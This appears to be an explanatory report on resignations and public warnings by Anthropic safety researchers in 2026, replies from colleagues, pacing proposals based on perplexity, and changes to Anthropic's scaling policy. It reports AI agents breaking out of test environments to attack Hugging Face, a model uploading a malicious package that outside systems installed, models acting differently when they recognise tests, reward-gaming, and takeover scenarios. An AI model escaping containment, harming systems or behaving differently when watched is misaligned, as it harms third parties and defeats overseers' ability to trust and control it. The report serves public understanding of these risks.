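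Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, touched on the same subject soon afterwards in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. On 17 February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on the interview in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, under a headline that described Amodei as admitting that the company struggles to balance safety with profits. Nothing indicates that he was answering Sharma, but if he did acknowledge such a struggle, Sharma's claim that pressure existed is hardly in dispute. It remains unclear whether that pressure changed what Anthropic did.

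Sharma has added very little to the letter. In the introduction to his Substack post, he wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly, and had not expected so many people to read the letter or to be invited onto podcasts and news programmes. He wrote that there was "a lot I want to share", but that he was entering a period of silence to rest and reflect. He neither corrected nor endorsed the reports that had turned his letter into an accusation.

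He ended the introduction by telling readers they would hear from him soon. No later public statement by him about Anthropic has come to light, though he may have made one that went unnoticed.

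## What did Jacob Coxon allege in September 2026, and what did his colleagues reply?

Jacob Coxon made a more direct accusation than Sharma, who had hinted at pressure inside one company. In a thread on X, which most reports date to Tuesday 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two senior Anthropic researchers soon replied in public that he was right about the danger.

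### His career

Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who works on pretraining. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and briefly tried commodity trading. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

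Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 and resigned after about four months. Some headlines wrongly put his time there at three years, which is roughly the length of his whole career in AI. He spent nearly all of that career at OpenAI, so he had much longer to form a view of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

Will DePue, who worked with Coxon at OpenAI, called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. A friend once tried to talk Coxon out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he carried on. He told the Hindustan Times that he had assumed governments would slow the technology down if they needed to.

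Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. A week before he resigned, he switched from pretraining to safety research, but this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". His firsthand knowledge of Anthropic was therefore mainly of pretraining, as he had barely started on its safety work.

### The claims in the thread

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reproduces most of the thread. The thread contains judgments about the two companies, forecasts, and reports of what other people think, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

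Coxon said that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build its own successors. Internal records could support this judgment of the companies' conduct, for example by showing that managers overruled safety staff to train or release a model. Coxon offered no such record and did not name a decision he thought was wrong.

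He also forecast that the companies would "soon" have superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". "Soon" is too vague to test. Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026) reports that he was more specific with The Wall Street Journal, saying that people could lose control by the end of 2027 in the most extreme scenarios. Even if that doesn't happen, he won't have been proved wrong, because he was describing only the extreme cases.

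In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He was reporting what others believe. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but express fear in private. He was in a position to hear such conversations, and an anonymous survey of staff at both companies could measure how common the belief is.

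The available survey evidence is only loosely related. Nolan cites a 2022 poll by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. But the poll covered researchers in general, not staff at the leading labs, and neither figure applies to this decade alone.

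The word "could" also doesn't specify how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent can agree with the sentence, and so can Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal reports that he put the risk of human extinction within ten years at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon then explained why people who believe this keep working. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Staff interviews or internal messages could test these claims about other people's beliefs and motives. The claim about Anthropic is easy to believe because it resembles the company's founding argument. Coxon accepted that his colleagues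 were sincere but rejected their conclusion.

Coxon called that conclusion "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the workplace messaging software. This is a moral and political judgment, so no leaked document could prove it, but it depends partly on the factual question of whether a better path exists. Coxon wrote that trying to "speedrun alignment" would require extraordinary confidence that there was none. Someone who thinks another lab or country would go ahead anyway can accept everything he reported and still disagree with his judgment.

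He was more hopeful about cooperation between American companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought such "warning shots" had made agreements to slow down more likely. But he did not think anyone was on track to prevent a global race. Stopping one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by urging other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down.

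### How the interviews narrowed the charge

Coxon was much kinder to Anthropic in interviews over the following days. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

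These answers clarify the thread. Coxon thought it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, even for a company that was behaving better than its rival. He was not reporting misconduct he had witnessed. Someone who saw only "neither company is acting responsibly" could easily have missed this distinction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* correctly explained that Coxon had called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

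One outside assessment also ranks Anthropic above OpenAI, but by a smaller margin than Coxon did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 index, according to Gonzales. Both received a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to Coxon's concern. The institute assessed policies, governance and disclosures up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack, so its grades provide little evidence about the events that alarmed him most.

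Coxon told CNN that current models could break into systems and perhaps do great damage to infrastructure, but were not clever enough to cause human extinction, according to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć*.

Coxon told Mills about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which he said helped people justify pressing ahead. This is a more specific criticism of Anthropic's culture than anything in the thread. If staff overestimate how reckless or how close their competitors are, they will accept risks that the real competition does not require. Coxon gave no example, and four months is not long to judge this.

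### Replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that "Jacob is correct here". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* prints his post, in which he wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. According to TVN24, he considered the risk from present models small.

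Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to about 2036, whereas Coxon's timeframe ended in 2030, so Hubinger's figure does not show that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in ten. The Next Web pointed out that the figure was a personal estimate, and nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because it concerns work he leads and was awkward for his employer.

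Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, also replied, stressing that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That supports Coxon's claim about what senior people say in private. Marks added that nobody yet knew how to align such systems reliably, and that existing methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

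Marks wrote that AI companies keep building because they fear less responsible competitors, which Coxon had also mentioned, and because they face commercial pressure. Commercial pressure is a less flattering explanation than the one Coxon's thread gave for Anthropic, and Marks still worked there when he offered it. But he was writing about AI companies in general and did not describe any decision that Anthropic had made for money.

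Coxon wrote that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies without anyone asking them to. That description fits OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face better than the four incidents Anthropic described on 9 September. Anthropic had given its models hacking exercises in test systems that were connected to the internet by mistake, so those models could reach real companies without breaking out.

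Joe Benton also warned about the race after leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He wrote on X that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human, and that "we may not survive this". He and Coxon had been on the same British olympiad team, three of whose six members went on to work for AI labs. The Hindustan Times does not quote him on why he left, so there is not enough evidence to count his departure as a public resignation.

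Hubinger and Marks confirmed part of what Coxon said. Both agreed that the danger was real, and Marks also agreed about the fear of competitors. Neither said that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger's remark that it was trying its best suggests that he thought otherwise. An employee can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that Anthropic is right to keep building it, which is more or less the argument on which the company was founded. The Next Web overstated what Hubinger had done when it wrote that he had put "the honest version" of Anthropic's record into words, because his post did not mention that the company had dropped its unilateral pause commitment.

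Replies from two named researchers can't show how widespread the belief is at Anthropic. Both work on alignment, a field that tends to attract people who are already worried about AI. A reply from someone who sells Claude to businesses or negotiates for computing power would have shown more about the company as a whole.

### Anthropic's own answer

Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). It later told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the benefits and dangers of increasingly capable AI. According to Gonzales's summary, the statement also mentioned research into how models arrive at their answers. Anthropic has also argued that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate with competitors on developing and releasing powerful models.

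This answer concedes the danger and has much in common with Coxon's own proposals, but it does not address his charge that the company had accepted a race it should have refused to join. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) set his criticism beside Anthropic's statement, made shortly before he left, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Dario Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

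SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar as saying that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk had better appear in its stock market listing documents. This is a good test of the company's sincerity, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic passed at least part of it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their next generations without supervision. That admission is narrower than Hubinger's, but the company made it officially.

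### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Coxon left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. An AFP report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, wrongly suggests that he kept some by saying he left before his shares "fully vested". He did keep shares in OpenAI, and said so at the time.

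On 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich interviewed Coxon at Stanford University and asked whether his OpenAI shares undermined what he said about AI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed the shares were "blood money" and that giving them up would help him take the moral high ground. Asked why he had not done so, he said, "I like money, bro." He added that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything, and suggested that Reich could stop asking the question.

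People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he changed his mind and pledged to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. By 19 November he had not named any recipients, and he has not disclosed how many shares he holds. The shares could be worth a great deal if OpenAI goes public in 2027, as AFP says it plans to. Outsiders cannot verify the pledge until he sells the shares and passes on the money.

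The episode made him look inconsistent, but it is weak evidence that money shaped his warning. His OpenAI shares gave him a reason to protect OpenAI and perhaps to damage its main competitor. But he criticised both companies and said Anthropic was clearly the more responsible, which is the opposite of what an OpenAI shareholder would want customers to hear.

His other answers at Stanford matter more for judging Anthropic. He said he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. He also said that the leading labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving en masse. In September he had attributed Anthropic's behavior to a sincere belief that nobody else would be careful, but by November he was describing the labs as financial entities that wanted to go as fast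 as possible. He had left Anthropic two months earlier and cited no new information from inside, so he probably formed the harsher opinion after leaving.

### The demand to refuse recursive self-improvement

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI," he told AFP, accusing the company of planning to start as early as 2027. He said the process could compress decades of AI research into months, and could produce highly dangerous AI by the end of 2027 if people did not understand the resulting systems.

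The accusation is hard to check because there is no agreed point at which recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins. No lab had announced a working version by September, according to SiliconANGLE, but Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI to automate parts of model development. In April, Anthropic said Claude had completed a research experiment with minimal human input. METR has found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

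In its prospectus, Anthropic rejects self-improvement *without supervision* and discusses possible policy changes "to keep humans in control". Coxon wanted the company to refuse recursive self-improvement altogether. In practice, they may disagree about how much research Claude can do before human supervision becomes nominal, though neither has specified an amount.

Another difficulty with asking Anthropic to refuse is that one company's refusal would not change what its staff expect of other companies. Coxon's thread described colleagues who would not stop because they expected others to carry on. He seems to have recognised this difficulty. According to IBTimes UK, he argued that Anthropic should lobby governments and work with other companies for a complete ban, and AFP's French report in Boursorama (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had no choice but to coordinate and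 slow down. By then he regarded the problem as political rather than technical. He planned to work for a non-profit but thought there was no longer enough time for safety research to solve the problem.

### Objections to the warning

Many critics complained that Coxon had provided no evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring warning signs. She also quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and thought the resulting fear would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had not revealed any non-public information or specific wrongdoing.

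Coxon largely accepts this. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he believes he only said in public what AI researchers tell one another in private. In any case, confidentiality rules would probably have stopped him from publishing the kind of documents Forlini wanted. But she was right that without them, regulators could not open an investigation based on his thread.

Her complaint that he did not say what anyone should do is less fair. In the thread, he proposed agreements between American labs and possibly a temporary ban on improving models, and he told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by limiting RSI. These ideas lack detail, but people can argue about them.

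Another objection is that he never explained how AI would kill people. The headline of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026) illustrates the problem, because being "smart enough to kill us" would make an AI able to kill but does not explain why it would try. Coxon described some of the steps elsewhere. He said that AI systems would take over AI research, progress would become too fast for people to follow, and the resulting systems would be able to hack anything and acquire resources while pursuing aims that nobody properly understands. The weakest step is the last, from a system people do not understand to one that acts against them.

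Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents offers some evidence on that step. Gonzales reports that the company found "recklessness", with models continuing their exercises even though they might cause harm. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. But the models were always trying to solve their assigned exercises, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped when Anthropic told it plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet. The incidents show that developers can fail to foresee what a model will do to finish a task, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would pursue a goal of its own against people's wishes.

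Coxon would probably reply that such tests are becoming less informative. He told Mills that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than elsewhere.

Others doubt the forecast itself. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang is an interested party too, since a slowdown would affect Nvidia's chip sales.

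Some supporters of faster AI development see the resignation as part of a coordinated plan to win regulation that would suit the biggest companies. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and only then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, some of whom quickly promoted his posts. Their help may explain how the warning spread, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Hubinger confirmed that the company lacks one.

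Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares much of Coxon's concern but sees an argument for continuing to develop AI quickly. According to Infostart, he thinks advanced AI may be needed to defend infrastructure against other AI systems. If so, a temporary ban on improving models could leave people less protected against anyone who ignored it, a risk Coxon did not discuss in his thread.

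## What did Shaya Zarkesh argue in his open letter to former colleagues?

Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon, argued in an open letter that the company has an interest in believing that nobody else will be careful, whether or not it is true. Coxon had described colleagues who kept racing because they expected this. Zarkesh dated the letter 26 November 2026, then updated and publicised it on 1 December, twelve days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

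Zarkesh, who had led a team that built internal research tools, wrote the letter after what he calls hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. He addressed it to his former colleagues because few of them had seen Anthropic from the outside. He is respectful throughout and writes that Dario Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world".

### From altruism to racing

Zarkesh starts from a belief that most people at Anthropic probably hold, that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good. If they are right, he writes, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". Falling behind then looks like a loss for the world as well as for the business, so a safety measure that slows the company down needs a very good justification. He says he gradually became disturbed by how high this bar seemed to be.

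But the case for staying ahead holds only while rivals are worse. If OpenAI would handle the lead about as well, the world gains little when Anthropic beats it and still suffers the harms of rushing. So the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors. Its employees do too, because becoming less cynical about other labs would make them less comfortable with their own work. A low opinion of rivals makes agreements with them harder to reach, and without agreements the race continues.

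The headline of Faisal (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, makes the belief Zarkesh's argument starts from sound more extreme than it is. His argument requires only that his colleagues think Anthropic is *more likely* than others to do good, which is much easier for a reasonable person to believe.

A small model helps to test the argument. Suppose that racing raises the chance that Anthropic leads by *p*. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic leads and *r* the chance if a rival leads. Let *h* be the harm of a faster race, measured as a reduction in the chance of a good outcome. Racing pays if

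*p* × (*a* − *r*) > *h*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 0.3, *a* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5. The gain from racing is then 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09, which outweighs a harm of 0.05. If the rival's figure, *r*, is 0.7 instead, the gain falls to 0.03 and racing does more harm than good. The break-even value of *r* is about 0.63. Two employees who disagree only about how responsible OpenAI is could therefore reach opposite conclusions about their own jobs, and neither has any way to measure *r*.

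Under this model, a mistaken belief that racing is justified could last. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus single-mindedly on recursive self-improvement (RSI). If that pressure makes a rival careless and lowers its figure from 0.7 to 0.5, an employee who does the calculation afterwards will conclude that racing was justified, even though racing caused the low figure.

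The model makes an important simplification by assuming that only the leader has influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which appeared the day before Zarkesh publicised his letter, Amodei (2026) says that the "race to the top" works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, *r* rises and leading is worth less. Amodei also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi picked up this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and argued that by racing for the lead Anthropic induces everyone else to race too.

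### His evidence, and what he gives Anthropic credit for

Zarkesh says Anthropic's strategy went through three stages. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) as desirable. The second stage fits the company's public statement in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up capabilities progress.

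The last stage is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full RSI, and the company's chief science officer wrote in December that it must avoid RSI "without human oversight". Both positions would allow Claude to do more and more research under supervision. Zarkesh and Anthropic may be describing the same policy, though he emphasizes where it leads and the company emphasizes the supervision.

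He cites two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition: the removal of the unilateral pause commitment, and Anthropic's retreat from a plan to drop zero data retention (ZDR), under which it does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Outsiders already knew about both. He describes no internal meeting or decision, although the high bar that disturbed him is the kind of thing only an employee would see. Confidentiality may explain the omission, but readers have to take his word about the bar.

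Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, the precedents it set for transparency, and its part in making people aware of AI's risks. He calls three recent steps meaningful sacrifices: bringing in embedded evaluators, delaying the next pretraining run, and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

He weighs this against two kinds of harm. First, he believes Anthropic accelerated the AI race by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping China through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Second, he thinks its "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and China have hampered cooperation at home and abroad.

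At least one Anthropic policy rests on a low opinion of other developers. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), the company restricted using its model Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier AI, and said it feared helping others build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. That could be prejudice or ordinary prudence. The record on China is mixed. Amodei wants to keep export controls, but he calls for the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomed the two governments' hotline for reporting AI incidents.

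Zarkesh writes that Anthropic no longer needs to justify its existence with a pessimistic view of its competitors. He does not conclude that the company should close, and he writes that it is now in an "extraordinary position" to influence how AI develops.

### OpenAI's published losses

Zarkesh's main example of a competitor acting in good faith came from OpenAI, a few days before he wrote the letter. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Labs guard these perplexity figures closely.

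OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses as log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of one) in text it has not trained on, in this case OpenAI's internal code. A lower score means better predictions. On the usual natural-logarithm scale, a score of 0.99 means that the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.76 is equivalent to a choice among about 2.1.

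Pachocki ties this seemingly small change to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 and says he does not know what they will be.

He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After meeting the first condition, labs could set another limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI had shared information but had not yet made any binding commitment.

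Zarkesh argued that OpenAI had disclosed enough information to make the publication "a true olive branch", because it had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, complained that the company was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, a problem that shared limits are meant to fix.

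Zarkesh also admitted that OpenAI "may well believe" that a limit based on perplexity would help it compete. He did not explain how, but figures Anthropic published three days after he publicised his letter suggest one way it could.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, released the company's own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was responding in kind. He then argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic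 uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. Such a rule favours whichever lab gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning. thezvi reads the curve in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as showing that this was true of OpenAI from 2023 until late 2025. Its pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit set now would restrict OpenAI too. Nobody can yet say which lab would reach a common limit first, because labs test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable score, 0.819, only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens.

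Kaplan also worried that developers could learn to game the number, and that a cap on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, external auditors inside the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build its successor. His and Pachocki's positions are closer than they first appear. Pachocki had himself listed the failure to capture reasoning gains as a weakness of perplexity, and he had never proposed using perplexity alone.

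Kaplan's article is a partial test of the letter. Zarkesh had warned that there would be "perfectly reasonable arguments" against almost any mechanism, and that Anthropic might find it hard to separate them from its competitive interests. Kaplan made some reasonable arguments, but any criticism of any metric would fit that warning, so they are weak evidence for it. The release of the curve is more informative, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic cannot treat a move by OpenAI as sincere. Anthropic published during the quiet period after its listing, which thezvi had thought might keep it silent until 14 December. A harder test would be whether it accepts a limit that weakens its competitive position.

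### What he asked of his former colleagues

Zarkesh asked his former colleagues at Anthropic to question "some of the very beliefs that got it here", above all the belief that competitors cannot be trusted. He used himself as an example, saying that his attitude to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been "far too cynical", as quoted by EconoTimes.

According to Faisal, Zarkesh also wants Amodei and Altman to speak to each other directly, and the labs to build trust instead of communicating only through essays and social media posts. He objected to what he saw as Amodei's dismissive reference to OpenAI's disclosure. He argued that Anthropic cannot lead by example when it has "alienated the people you are trying to influence".

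These requests are modest compared with Coxon's demand that Anthropic refuse RSI altogether. A conversation takes very little effort, and Zarkesh has a good reason for thinking it necessary. Even with outside evaluators in every lab, an agreement to slow down would leave plenty of judgment calls, and each company would have to trust the others to follow the spirit of the agreement.

It is less clear how much improved relations would achieve. The Irish Times reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down. Both were also preparing to list their shares and faced competitive Chinese models. None of those obstacles comes from Anthropic's opinion of Altman. The same report says Amodei published an essay that month calling for a slower pace and Altman quickly agreed, which complicates the picture of Anthropic as too suspicious to cooperate.

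### Replies to the letter

Anthropic declined to comment, according to Faisal, who cites Business Insider. Two senior researchers had answered Coxon within days, but no Anthropic employee appears to have replied to Zarkesh by name. The closest thing to a defence is Amodei's essay, which was not written as a reply. He says the company has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

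Anthropic's best reply is that its distrust may be justified, since having an incentive to believe something doesn't make it false. The founders also had a low opinion of OpenAI's leadership before they had that incentive, because they left over a disagreement before Anthropic existed. Since then, OpenAI's exit agreements and its agents' attack on Hugging Face have given them more reason for it. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, also thought Anthropic was much more responsible. If *r* in the model is 0.5, keeping Anthropic ahead is the right thing to do.

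Zarkesh could answer that an opinion formed in 2020 needs revising from time to time, and that the incentive explains why people might not do it. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest a narrower gap than Coxon saw. When the gap is narrow, even a little harm from a faster race outweighs the benefit of leading.

Distrust also doesn't have to prevent an agreement. A company that expects its rivals to cheat has good reason to want rules that someone else enforces, and Amodei's proposals for legislation and embedded evaluators are of that kind. Zarkesh's worry applies more to the period before any law exists, when labs have to decide whether to go first.

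Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic has probably made the world worse is much weaker than his argument about incentives. To support it, he would have to estimate how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have moved without Anthropic, and how much safety research and regulation would never have happened. He gives no figures for either. The claim is an informed judgment by someone who spent nearly two years at Anthropic, but other informed people disagree.

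His own position may have influenced him too. He changed his mind during months of conversations that included employees of other labs, who have their own reasons to think well of their employers. People who quit a job also generally prefer to believe they were right to leave. But he probably had a financial reason to think well of Anthropic, since on ordinary terms he would have earned some shares before he left.

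An employee can reject Zarkesh's verdict on Anthropic and still accept the point about incentives. The overall judgment depends heavily on how responsible OpenAI is, which Anthropic's staff are poorly placed to judge themselves. They would do better to ask someone with no stake in either company.

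## Did Anthropic weaken its scaling policy, as its critics say?

Zarkesh is right that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, but the company had already made the commitment conditional in a footnote in October 2024, sixteen months before the widely reported rewrite. This complaint is easier to check than most of his letter because Anthropic publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

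### How the first version worked

In September 2023, Anthropic defined two safety levels in detail. ASL-2 covered the models it already had. A model reached ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could learn from search engines and textbooks. The company defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

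Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have "containment measures" ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. These were mainly security measures to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Anthropic also had to have "deployment measures" ready before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. For example, one requirement was that leading experts could not get seriously harmful help from the model after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous subject.

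Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the level that worried the company. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the warning would come at about 10. A model tested at just under 10 would not trigger the warning, but it would be tested again by just under 40, well short of 60.

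If a test gave a warning and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The only stated exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. But the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the published promise did not bind Anthropic as a contract with outsiders would have.

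### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic revised the policy three times before rewriting it in February 2026. The table shows the changes that matter most to the dispute, with the reasons the company gave in versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer | Test at least every six months, with no fixed buffer | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones, and nobody could predict the buffer reliably |
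| 2.0, October 2024 | Early signs of self-replication trigger ASL-3 | They trigger more testing and faster preparation | Abilities at that level would not need ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A rival's dangerous model does not excuse Anthropic's own | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk |
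| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next level before training a model at the current one | Review all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers insiders, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers did not depend on theft |
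| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Security against state-level attackers at the highest research threshold | The same security as a recommendation for the whole industry | One company would find it very hard to meet alone |

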